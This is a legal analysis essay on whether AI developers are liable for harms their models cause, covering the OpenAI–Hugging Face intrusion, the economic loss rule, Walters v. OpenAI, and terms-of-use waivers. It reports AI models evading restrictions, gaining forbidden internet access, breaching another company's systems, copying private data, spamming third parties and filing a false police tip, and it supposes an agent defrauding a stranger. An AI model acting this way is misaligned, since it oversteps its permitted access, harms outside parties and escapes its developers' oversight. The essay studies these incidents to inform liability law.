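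Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, the passwords and digital keys its services use. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The only customer content involved was five datasets, apparently related to cybersecurity tests, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. OpenAI says its models also copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

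Hugging Face also found no sign that the models had written to its databases or extracted them in bulk. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this finding covers only the machines and logs the company examined.

Neither company appears to have published a total cost. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, tightened its controls and hired outside forensic specialists. Much of that work was done to find out what had happened and prevent a repeat, so it is harder to describe as repairing damaged property.

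Other organisations had smaller losses. The models used four accounts on other online services during the incident, according to OpenAI (2026). *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September the company had notified dozens of third parties about this and other episodes. Some of these parties may have to clean up unwanted posts, which OpenAI calls "agent spam".

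The evidence of carelessness looks fairly strong. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) names overlooked cybersecurity basics as the immediate lesson. OpenAI concedes in its own account that an internal team had noticed disallowed internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand the wider problem, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI could still ask a jury to assign part of the fault to Hugging Face, which had its own weaknesses to fix, but that would only reduce the damages.

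### Who has sued

The press has not reported any suit by Hugging Face itself. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its help and said he saw no malicious intent, according to TechCentral.ie. Negligence does not require malice, so his remark would not defeat a claim. But a company that works with OpenAI has commercial reasons not to sue it.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court in September. LASST's central argument is that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It asks the court to prevent further hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. The state of California filed its own suit in November, and OpenAI responded that it appeared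 to have been singled out (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

LASST relies on California's computer crime statute, not on negligence. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the statute covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. LASST also cites a newer California law that stops developers from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously, but that law does not expand the kinds of loss plaintiffs can recover for in negligence.

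The main difficulty for anyone suing under the computer crime statute is meeting its "knowingly" requirement. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. But knowing that models sometimes evade restrictions is not clearly the same as knowing that they will enter another company's computers.

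The statute would still suit Hugging Face well, because it lets the owner of a computer system recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, even if nothing was altered. Negligence law does not guarantee recovery of that cost. OpenAI will probably also dispute LASST's right to sue, because LASST does not own the systems.

### The two branches of the economic loss rule

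People generally must take reasonable care to avoid causing physical harm, but under Section 1 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Economic Harm, there is "no general duty to avoid the unintentional infliction of economic loss on another". A judge can often apply this rule on a motion to dismiss, based only on the losses the claimant alleges.

Lawyers use the name "economic loss rule" for two situations. In one, a stranger loses money because of harm to someone else, or because of careless information meant for someone else. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller, and the company that had chartered the ship lost the use of it for two weeks. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the charterer could not recover from the dry dock because it did not own the ship.

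In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had certified the balance sheet of an insolvent rubber importer, and a lender that relied on the certificate lost its money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, refused to make the accountants liable for carelessness. He feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The lender could still try to prove fraud.

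In the other situation, the claimant is disappointed with what it received under a contract. If a pharmacy chain pays for a model and loses business because the model answers customers badly, the contract normally decides what the developer owes. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022). A homeowner accused his bank of carelessly handling his request to change his loan terms. The court held that he could not use negligence law to impose duties that the loan contracts did not contain.

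Hugging Face would mainly face the branch of the bar that covers strangers, unless it had an agreement with OpenAI that covered the intrusion. A business customer of OpenAI would mainly face the branch that covers contracts, and then any limit on damages it had accepted.

### Why courts refuse to compensate financial loss

Cardozo's worry about unlimited liability is still the main reason for the bar on purely financial losses. A car crash injures the people near it, but it may also block a bridge and delay thousands of others. They may lose sales or miss meetings, and their employers and customers may lose money too. A careless moment could therefore produce claims far out of proportion to the fault. Courts restrict claims for emotional distress partly for the same reason. The worry applies with some force to general-purpose models, since thousands of businesses may depend on one developer.

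The modern California authority is *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A well at a gas storage site near Los Angeles leaked for almost four months, and thousands of nearby residents temporarily left their homes. Businesses within five miles of the site lost customers and sued the gas company for the lost income, but they did not allege damage to their property. The California Supreme Court unanimously held that they had no negligence claim, even though their losses were foreseeable.

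The court struggled with where to cut off liability for purely financial losses. A shop five miles from the leak is hardly different from one slightly further away, and a shop's supplier may lose as much as the shop. Requiring property damage gives judges a boundary they can apply without choosing a distance. An intrusion into a hosting company raises the same difficulty, and because the company's customers are spread around the world, a court could not use distance to limit liability.

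Economists add that a claimant's loss can be somebody else's gain. If a shop closes for a week, some of its customers buy the same goods from a competitor. If the company whose carelessness closed the shop had to pay for every lost sale, it would pay more than the harm to society. A business also knows its own income better than a stranger does, and it can buy insurance against interruptions.

These reasons are weaker when a developer's model intrudes on one company, because that company is a single, identifiable victim and letting it recover need not let everyone else recover too. New Jersey's highest court took this view of identifiable victims in *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985). A rail yard accident had forced an airline to evacuate its terminal at Newark airport and cancel flights. The court let the airline sue for its lost business because the railroad had reason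 to foresee harm to that particular kind of neighbour. Most states have not followed New Jersey.

The argument that contracts can allocate losses is also weaker when the victim has no contract with the developer. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, favours letting developers and their customers divide foreseeable risks by contract. A reader replied that this leaves out third parties, who never agreed to the contract and can do less than the developer to make the model safe. Hugging Face had no chance to negotiate over OpenAI's internal tests. It could protect its own systems and buy insurance, but only OpenAI could decide how to contain its models.

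### When a claimant can recover anyway

The simplest way to avoid the rule is to show property damage. A claimant who owns damaged property can recover the cost of repairing it and the income lost while it was out of use. If OpenAI's models had physically destroyed a Hugging Face server, the resulting loss of revenue would not have been *pure* economic loss.

California also makes an exception for special relationships. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a county hired a contractor to renovate an airport building where it leased space to a restaurant. The contractor finished late, and the restaurant lost business. The California Supreme Court let the restaurant sue even though the restaurant had no contract with the contractor. The court weighed several factors, including how far the work was intended to affect the restaurant, how foreseeable the harm was, and how closely the delay was connected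 to the harm.

*J'Aire* would probably not help Hugging Face. The court in the gas leak decision explained that this exception usually depends on a transaction meant to benefit the claimant, and the gas company had not been storing gas to benefit the local shops. OpenAI was not testing its models to benefit Hugging Face either. The exception would fit better if, for example, a hospital group hired a developer to set up a billing model for a named clinic, and the developer's delay left the clinic unable to send bills.

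Negligent misstatement is another exception, and it could matter a great deal for chatbots. A business that carelessly gives false information to guide somebody's financial decision can be liable to that person. Suppose a shop owner pays for a chatbot service and asks whether her products are exempt from sales tax. The chatbot wrongly says they are, and she pays $40,000 in penalties. The exception could cover her purely financial loss because the developer supplied the answer to guide her decision, but she would still have to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable. A bank that lent her money relying on the same answer would have a much weaker claim, since the developer never intended to guide the bank.

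Some courts have also relaxed the rule for stolen personal data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves took data about 62,000 current and former employees of a Pennsylvania medical centre and used some of it to file false tax returns. The state's highest court held that an employer that collects such data must take reasonable care to protect it, and that the economic loss rule did not bar the employees' claim. The defendant had stored the data, so the decision would fit a suit against a hacked hosting company better than one against the developer whose model broke in.

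### Whether corrupted data is damaged property

Because property damage makes such a difference, a victim of an intrusion will try to describe its lost or altered files as property. The law is unsettled on whether files count as property.

California's leading case on harm to computer systems is *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former Intel employee sent six mass emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff. Employees lost time reading them, and the company spent time and money trying to block them. Intel sued for trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with somebody's movable property. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim by four votes to three because the emails had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked. Intel's spending on blocking the emails did not count as such damage.

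*Hamidi* was about an intentional tort, but its reasoning would influence a negligence case. It suggests that altering or deleting files can count as damage if the system no longer works properly, but that merely reading them does not. Hugging Face could answer that Hamidi himself bypassed no security barrier, whereas an intruder with high-level access leaves a server that its owner can no longer trust. Even if that server runs exactly as before, it may be worth little until someone rebuilds it.

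Other decisions differ on whether electronic data is treated like physical property. In *Ward General v. Employers Fire* (2003), a California appeals court held that a company that had lost its database had suffered no "direct physical loss" under its insurance policy. New York's highest court held in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007) that someone can wrongfully take electronic records just as he can take paper ones. Neither court decided what counts as damage in negligence, because *Ward* was about the wording of an insurance policy and *Thyroff* concerned a company that had deliberately locked a man out of his records.

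It seems better to treat corrupted files as damaged property. A careless visitor who burned a company's paper ledger would have damaged its property, and the company needs an electronic ledger for the same reasons. This view also carries little risk of unlimited liability, because each file has an owner and a finite restoration cost. The comparison works less well for copied data, because copying leaves the original intact. The owner may still lose the value of keeping the data secret. For instance, a private test of AI models becomes less useful once its answers are public.

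Delta Air Lines' suit against the security company CrowdStrike may produce more guidance. In July 2024 CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued in a Georgia court, putting its losses at more than $500 million. In May 2025 the judge let claims for gross negligence and computer trespass go forward. CrowdStrike had argued that the economic loss rule limited Delta to claims under its contract, but the judge held at that stage that Delta had alleged breaches of duties that existed independently of the contract.

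The ruling helps claimants because most of Delta's alleged loss came from interrupted business, not from replacing computers. A developer could be in a similar position to CrowdStrike if its agent pushed a faulty change to a customer's machines. But Delta also alleged that CrowdStrike had put unauthorised code on its computers, which Georgia law separately prohibits. A customer that had agreed to let an agent change its files would find that argument harder to make. The ruling is also only one trial judge's view of the allegations, and CrowdStrike can still rely on the contract's limit on damages.

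### A worked example

Suppose a developer carelessly lets a model out of an internal test, and the model corrupts files at a hosting company. The host spends $2 million restoring the files and $1 million investigating other systems that turn out to be undamaged. It also loses $5 million in revenue, and its customers lose $20 million in sales because their online shops go down. These invented figures total $28 million.

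Assume that $3 million of the lost revenue came from services that could not run without the corrupted files, and that the other $2 million came from healthy services that the host shut down as a precaution.

| Loss | Amount | Likely result in negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the corrupted files | $2 million | Recoverable if the court treats data as property |
| Revenue from services that needed those files | $3 million | Recoverable on the same condition |
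| Revenue from healthy services shut down as a precaution | $2 million | Doubtful |
| Investigating undamaged systems | $1 million | Doubtful |
| Customers' lost sales | $20 million | Not recoverable in most states |

The host should therefore recover about $5 million if the court treats the files as property. If it does not, all $28 million may count as pure economic loss, and the developer could owe nothing in negligence.

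Whether the host can recover the two doubtful sums, $3 million together, depends on how the court views precautions. The host can rely on section 919 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which lets people recover what they reasonably spent to avert harm after a wrongdoer endangered their protected interests. Checking the neighbouring machines after finding corrupted files is plainly reasonable. The developer will cite *Hamidi* and reply that spending money on an undamaged system does not make it damaged. The host's argument is stronger if the investigation also helped it repair the files, and weakest if the model had touched nothing.

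The customers resemble the charterer in *Robins Dry Dock* and the shops in the gas leak case, because their websites failed when somebody else's property stopped working. A customer whose own files were corrupted has a better claim, because it can argue that the developer damaged its property too. Two online shops with identical lost sales might then get different results if only one had stored its catalogue on the damaged machines.

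The developer could still end up paying some of the $20 million indirectly. If the host's contracts require it to compensate customers for downtime, the host could try to recover those payments from the developer as a consequence of the damage to its files. Hosting contracts usually limit such payments to a small part of the customer's fees, so the amount would probably be modest.

Hugging Face seems to have a weaker case than the invented host, because it reported no corrupted public files and much of its work resembles the $1 million investigation. Its best claim is probably for the machines it had to rebuild. Replacing credentials is more like changing a lock after a stranger has copied the key, which the owner has good reason to do even though the old lock isn't broken.

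### A model that defrauds a stranger

The rule seems hardest to defend when a model takes money by deceit, as in Ramakrishnan's example of a model that defrauds a stranger. A developer might give an agent the task of raising money online, and the agent might invent an investment and persuade a retired teacher to send it $200,000. She would have no bodily injury or property damage, and she would never have had a contract with the developer.

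If an employee had done this while raising money for the company, the teacher could normally sue the company for the employee's fraud, because employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. But a model is not legally an employee, or a person who can commit fraud. She could sue the developer for its own fraud only by proving that somebody there meant to deceive her or knew about the deception. If the developer was merely careless, the economic loss rule is an obstacle to suing it for negligence. She may therefore have no claim for damages in tort, even though the same conduct by a human would be a serious crime. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the developer's duty to cover such cases.

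She might be able to use an existing doctrine instead. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), a partner at a subsidiary of an investment bank tricked a foundation into putting about $25 million into a fictitious investment. The foundation sued the bank for negligent supervision, a doctrine that makes an employer liable for its own carelessness in managing an employee it knew or should have known was dangerous. The foundation had lost only money, but New York's highest court let the claim proceed because the foundation had alleged warning signs that the bank should have investigated.

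The teacher could argue that a developer supervises its model at least as closely as a bank supervises its partners. The developer's safety tests may even give better evidence of a known tendency than an employer usually has. If the tests showed the model lying to people to complete tasks, the developer had notice before it let the model approach strangers.

To accept this, a court would have to extend negligent supervision, which has always concerned human employees, to an AI agent. It would also have to extend the doctrine to a complete stranger, whereas the foundation was a prospective client of the bank's subsidiary. That difference may matter less if the agent approached the teacher as a customer, and would matter more if the agent had stolen from someone the developer had no wish to do business with. Judges outside New York might also decide that a plaintiff cannot avoid a rule barring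 recovery for a loss by calling the claim negligent supervision.

### Nippon Life's suit over its legal bills

An insurer is already testing whether a stranger can recover financial losses from a developer. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. The insurer alleges that, after settling a disability claim against it, a woman asked ChatGPT about her lawyer's advice, dismissed the lawyer, and tried to reopen the case. ChatGPT allegedly helped her write dozens of court filings that had no legal basis. The insurer wants $300,000 for the cost of responding to them and $10 million in punitive damages.

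Nippon Life did not base its case on negligence. Its claims include interference with a contract (the settlement) and abuse of process, which means using court procedures for an improper purpose. This choice makes sense because a negligence claim for legal bills would be a claim for purely financial loss by a stranger to the defendant, and Illinois courts have applied the economic loss rule firmly since *Moorman v. National Tank* (1982). The rule does not protect defendants who cause financial loss intentionally.

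The insurer's claim avoids the bar on purely financial losses, but the insurer must show that OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally caused its breach. The woman may have told ChatGPT about the settlement, but it is doubtful that anyone at OpenAI had heard of it. A court would have to treat what she typed as the company's knowledge and the chatbot's encouragement as the company's intention. The retired teacher would need a court to take a similar step to prove fraud.

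Even if the court takes that step, OpenAI can argue that the woman herself decided to file the papers. It can also point out that American litigants usually pay their own lawyers. Judges can penalise people who file baseless papers, which gives the court a reason to rely on those penalties instead.

### Careless conduct without a recoverable loss

Negligence law requires actual harm, so a claimant who proves only that the defendant was careless gets nothing. In trespass, by contrast, someone who walks across a neighbour's land without permission can owe a token sum even if he damages nothing. Several recent AI incidents may not have caused the harm that negligence requires. An OpenAI agent entered a public portal for Australian health statistics in June 2026, and the government said that the agent had accessed no personal information, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in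 AI safety* (2026). The same timeline describes a failed attempt, apparently by OpenAI agents, to hack the website of the U.S. Education Department's civil rights office.

Anthropic reported similar behaviour by its Claude models in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). The models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

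In one of these cases, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). The city may have lost some staff time, but that is a financial loss. American courts also generally don't let governments charge a careless party for ordinary public services unless a statute allows it. If detectives had believed the tip and injured an innocent man while arresting him, he could have sued over a recognised harm, even though Anthropic's precautions would have been the same.

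## Walters v. OpenAI and what disclaimers and terms of use can exclude

Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI in Georgia, lost partly because he had suffered no harm that a court could compensate. His suit is better known for the weight the judge gave to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Developers put such warnings next to the chat box and repeat them in their terms of use, where they also cap damages and choose who will hear disputes. These terms can limit negligence claims by users and business customers, or move them out of court, but they have much less effect on people who never accepted them.

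### A false accusation with one reader

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, editor of the gun news website AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had filed against the attorney general of Washington state. According to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the document, and it replied that it could not access the internet or retrieve documents. After he tried the link twice more, it told him that the complaint accused Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, of embezzling the foundation's money.

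Riehl knew the foundation well because he sat on its board. He had also received a press release about the real suit, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). Within about an hour and a half he established that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

Walters sued for defamation, the tort of harming someone's reputation with a false statement. Under Georgia law, he had to prove that OpenAI was at least negligent. OpenAI relied on its warnings from the start, telling the court in 2023 that a line below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". It also argued that Riehl could not have understood the output as defamatory. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the court refused to dismiss the suit and gave no explanation. OpenAI therefore had to go through discovery despite its warnings.

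In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three grounds, each sufficient by itself:

- Meaning: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating actual facts about Walters.
- Fault: Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent. As a public figure he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or probably false, and he could not.
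- Damages: Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss. He could not claim punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

### How much the warnings mattered

Cason relied on the general disclaimers and several other facts in finding that the output had no defamatory meaning. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link and that its knowledge ended before the lawsuit began. Riehl also knew from experience that it sometimes invented answers, and he did not believe this one. The ruling therefore does not establish that a general disclaimer alone would have been enough for a reader who knew less.

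The warnings mattered less to the negligence question than Walters's failure to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing false output, and Walters offered nothing in reply. Loeb & Loeb report that Cason also counted OpenAI's disclosures about errors in its favour.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent simply for releasing ChatGPT when it knew the model would make things up. Cason answered that this would be strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every error however careful it had been. Her reasoning makes it harder to sue a developer only for releasing an imperfect model. It has little bearing on *Raine*, where the parents object to particular instructions that OpenAI gave its model.

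The court did not treat the terms of use as a contract in any of its three grounds, although OpenAI had told the court that Walters himself had accepted them. It considered the warnings only as evidence of what Riehl understood and how much care OpenAI took.

Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" before passing on a rumour, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). The comparison has some support in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), where the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a writer who accuses someone of lying cannot escape liability just by adding "in my opinion". But the comparison is imperfect because a gossip's listeners may believe the rumour, while the only person who read ChatGPT's statement about Walters did not believe it.

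The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to teach much. He also points out that nobody would have reason to bring such claims if disclaimers alone could defeat them. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects that as people trust AI more, it will become harder to defend the assumption that users doubt what they read. She thinks a claimant in England would also struggle on these facts, because English law requires serious harm to reputation and the only reader was sceptical.

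A suit by a company that lost business would be a more serious test. The solar installer Wolf River Electric has sued Google in Minnesota, alleging that customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI summaries falsely reported that the state was suing the installer. If those customers believed what they read, Google cannot argue, as OpenAI did about Riehl, that the reader doubted the output.

AEI argues that Cason's ruling encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to check what a chatbot tells them. The argument seems right for journalists, whose job includes checking, but it offers less to the person defamed, who cannot control whether a reader checks.

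### Four uses of a disclaimer

A developer can use a disclaimer in four ways, and each has different limits:

- Evidence of care: the developer argues that warning people was a reasonable precaution.
- A reason not to rely: the developer argues that the user should not have trusted the answer.
- A waiver or cap: the user agrees by contract not to sue, or to accept no more than a certain sum.
- A choice of forum: the user agrees to bring any claim before a private arbitrator or in a particular court.

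A warning is most useful as evidence of care when it identifies the danger and the user can act on it. In the pharmacy example, "this medicine can make you sleepy, so do not drive" might have prevented the crash. "Answers may contain mistakes" probably would not have, because the customer had no reason to suspect this particular answer. If that general warning leads 5 of every 100 customers to check a wrong answer, about 95 percent of the expected harm remains for the developer to weigh against the cost of further precautions. Under the commentary to the Restatement on products liability, a warning likewise does not excuse an unsafe design when a safer one is reasonably available.

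A warning can also hurt the developer, because it proves that the developer knew about the risk.

The reliance argument is strongest when the plaintiff sues over carelessly provided information. The shop owner who paid $40,000 in tax penalties after asking a chatbot about sales tax must prove that she reasonably relied on its answer. She may lose if the developer told her to check with an accountant.

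A warning in the wrong place may not help, however. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, although another page of its website gave the correct rule. A Canadian tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the passenger had no reason to think one page more reliable than another. He received only about 800 Canadian dollars, and the defendant was a deployer, but the same reasoning could apply to a developer that runs its own chatbot.

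If a physically injured user ignored a warning, that usually reduces the damages rather than ending the claim. A jury might assign 20 percent of the fault to the customer who took the tablets and drove. Under several liability, the cyclist must then try to collect that share from her, which can cost him money even though he never saw the warning.

### What OpenAI and xAI ask users to accept

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January, cover individual users outside Europe. Users agree that "Output may not always be accurate", that they use it at their "sole risk", and that they will not treat it as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI limits its total liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater, and excludes liability for indirect losses such as lost profits.

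A customer who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240, and one who pays nothing at most $100. For a $300,000 injury, the cap would remove more than 99.9 percent of the claim. OpenAI's limits apply only "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law", so a court has to decide how much of the clause is enforceable.

A user can argue that the cap does not apply to negligence claims, because it covers OpenAI's liability "under these Terms" and negligence claims arise from a duty that tort law imposes without any contract. California courts also require a company that wants to escape liability for its own negligence to say so clearly and explicitly. The clause does not have to use the word "negligence", but OpenAI's would be safer if it did.

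OpenAI also requires arbitration. A private arbitrator decides the dispute without a jury, and the user gives up the right to join a class action. New users can opt out within 30 days, and anyone can still use a small claims court. If the same lawyers bring at least 25 similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company handles them in batches of up to 50.

Arbitration leaves the negligence claim intact, since the arbitrator is supposed to apply the same tort law. But it usually allows less discovery, offers very little room for appeal, and produces no precedent, so one injured user's success would do little to help the next.

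xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, relies on a choice of court. Its terms send disputes "exclusively" to the federal court for the Northern District of Texas or to state courts in two Texas counties, in the wording archived by ConductAtlas. The user keeps a judge and the possibility of an appeal, but may have to sue far from home.

### Whether the user agreed at all

A clause in the terms of use binds only people who accepted the terms. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), a federal appeals court in California required a website to give users reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms and to get a clear sign that they agreed. Users rarely read terms of use, but a user who clicks a button below a prominent notice has usually agreed to them, even if she never opened them.

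xAI has lost two rulings on this point. In August 2026 a federal judge found that Grok's terms were not conspicuous enough to bind a user who had sued over privacy, and refused to move his case to Texas, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid*. Goldman, in *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, explains that both sides accepted that the case belonged in Texas if the user had validly agreed to the terms. The dispute was therefore about the design of a sign-up screen.

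In October another federal judge, Noël Wise, refused to send Grok subscriber Devin Rose's claims to arbitration. Rose had opened a free account in March 2025 and complained about later charges of $30 a month. Wise held that the sign-up page had not given him reasonably conspicuous notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026). Neither case involved an injury, but an injured user could make the same argument.

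A developer can fix this with a larger notice and a checkbox, so the rulings probably help people with older accounts more than future users. A developer can also lose its right to arbitrate by waiting too long. In *Quach v. California Commerce Club* (2024), an employer fought a lawsuit for 13 months before asking for arbitration. The California Supreme Court held that the employer had given up the right, whether or not the delay had harmed the employee.

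### When courts refuse to enforce a waiver

Even a user who plainly agreed to a waiver can challenge it. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code forbids contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. The California Supreme Court extended this rule to some waivers of ordinary negligence in *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963). The university's hospital had required a patient to release it from liability before admitting him. The court refused to enforce the release because it affected the public interest.

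The court listed six features of such contracts, not all of which have to be present. The business is suitable for public regulation. It provides a service of great public importance that is a practical necessity for some people. It offers this service to anyone who qualifies. It has much more bargaining power than its customers. Its standard contract does not let them pay extra for protection against negligence. The customer is under the business's control and exposed to its carelessness.

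ChatGPT fits several of these. OpenAI offers it to the general public on standard terms, which do not let users pay extra for protection against negligence. A more expensive subscription can raise the cap, but only to what the user paid in the past year. OpenAI will reply that nobody has to use a chatbot, competitors exist, and users are not under its control as a patient in surgery is under the surgeon's. California courts have generally enforced waivers for gyms and dangerous sports because people can do without them.

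Whether a waiver is enforceable may depend on what the person used ChatGPT for. Someone who asks about a medicine needs help more than someone who asks for a poem. OpenAI can point out that it tells users in its terms not to substitute ChatGPT for a doctor. The claimant can answer that OpenAI launched a feature for health questions in January 2026. Courts seem least likely to enforce a waiver when the developer invited the use that caused the injury.

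California courts also refuse to enforce advance releases of liability for gross negligence, which means an extreme departure from ordinary care. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a 14-year-old girl with developmental disabilities drowned at a city summer camp. Her mother had signed a release, but the California Supreme Court held that it could not cover gross negligence. A family could try to use this rule if it can prove that a developer ignored repeated alarms about one account.

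In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that section 1668 also prevents a company from limiting damages for its own wilful wrongs, even when both parties are businesses. A barbecue sauce company had accused its manufacturer of trying to copy the sauce and sell the copy to the sauce company's main customer. Their contract excluded lost profits and punitive damages. Parties can still limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract, and often for ordinary negligence.

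An injured user can more easily overcome a disclaimer or waiver if the court treats the chatbot as a product. Under section 18 of the Restatement on products liability, disclaimers and waivers "do not bar or reduce otherwise valid products-liability claims" for harm to people from new products. The dispute in *Garcia* over whether an app is a product could therefore decide both whether strict liability applies and whether a $100 cap does. Some legislatures have passed or are considering bans on waivers by AI companies.

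### Minors

Under California's Family Code, a minor can usually cancel a contract before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the minor dies within that period, the heirs can cancel it. In *Coughenour v. Del Taco* (2020), a restaurant worker signed an arbitration agreement at 16 and kept working for several months after turning 18. A California appeals court let her cancel the agreement by suing.

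OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission. That is weaker than a parent's signature on a release, which California courts have accepted as binding on the child. Some courts also object to a minor keeping the benefits of a contract while rejecting its burdens. In *E.K.D. v. Facebook* (2012), a federal judge in Illinois enforced Facebook's forum-selection clause against minors because they were still using the site. That reasoning has little force when the child has died or closed the account.

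A mother from Texas told a U.S. Senate committee in September 2025 that Character Technologies had forced her into arbitration under terms of use that her son had supposedly accepted at 15. She said the terms capped the company's liability at $100. The company has denied arguing that the cap applied to her case.

In its answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI cited both its parental permission requirement and the clause that users use ChatGPT at their "sole risk". The first argument weakens the second, because if Adam had no permission, as OpenAI suggests, it is harder to claim that he validly accepted the terms. Breaking OpenAI's rules may still count as evidence of misuse or shared fault, even without a valid contract.

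### Whether the terms bind a user's family

A death usually gives rise to two claims. The estate can bring the claim the dead person would have had, and any contract that bound him normally binds the estate. His relatives can sue separately for wrongful death over their own loss, and they may never have seen the terms of use.

California nevertheless allows a valid waiver to defeat the relatives' claim. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a 19-year-old who had signed a release drowned during a scuba diving course. A California appeals court held that he could not sign away his parents' right to sue, but that his agreement to accept the risk of the defendants' negligence gave the defendants a complete defence. A bereaved family therefore has to attack the waiver itself, for instance under *Tunkl* or because the user was a minor.

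States disagree about whether an arbitration agreement signed only by the person who died binds relatives who sue for wrongful death. California generally does not require those relatives to arbitrate, though it makes an exception for some medical malpractice agreements. Texas's highest court held in *In re Labatt Food Service* (2009) that an employee's agreement bound his family because their claim depended on his. Florida's highest court reached a similar result in a nursing home case, *Laizure v. Avante* (2013).

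### St. Clair v. xAI and victims who have accounts

A developer cannot normally use its terms against bystanders, because they have not agreed to them. But a popular chatbot has so many users that a victim may well have an account. Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January 2026. She alleged that Grok had produced sexual images of her without her consent, including one that depicted her as a child, according to Baldocchi's *Defective by Design*. When she sued, she had an account on X, the social network where Grok operates.

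xAI moved the case to federal court and filed its own suit in Texas, accusing St. Clair of breaching the terms of service by suing in New York. She argued that the terms did not apply, because she was suing over images made of her and not over her own use of the platform, as Fortune (2026) reported. In the Texas case she called xAI's suit "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026). xAI asked the Texas court to keep its suit alive, as Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports.

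So far xAI has won the dispute over where the case will be heard. The New York court ordered the case transferred to Texas, and in July 2026 the judge refused to delay the transfer while St. Clair asked a federal appeals court to intervene. He held that she had not shown she was likely to succeed there, according to Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026).

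The transfer may change the law that governs her claims, though it does not end them. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Atlantic Marine* (2013) that when a federal court transfers a case to enforce a valid forum-selection clause, the new court uses its own state's rules to decide which state's law applies. The clause can therefore affect whether the developer owed a duty of care and how a jury divides the fault.

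Other people who say Grok made sexual images of them are pursuing a proposed class action in federal court in California. The judge declined to pause the case or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

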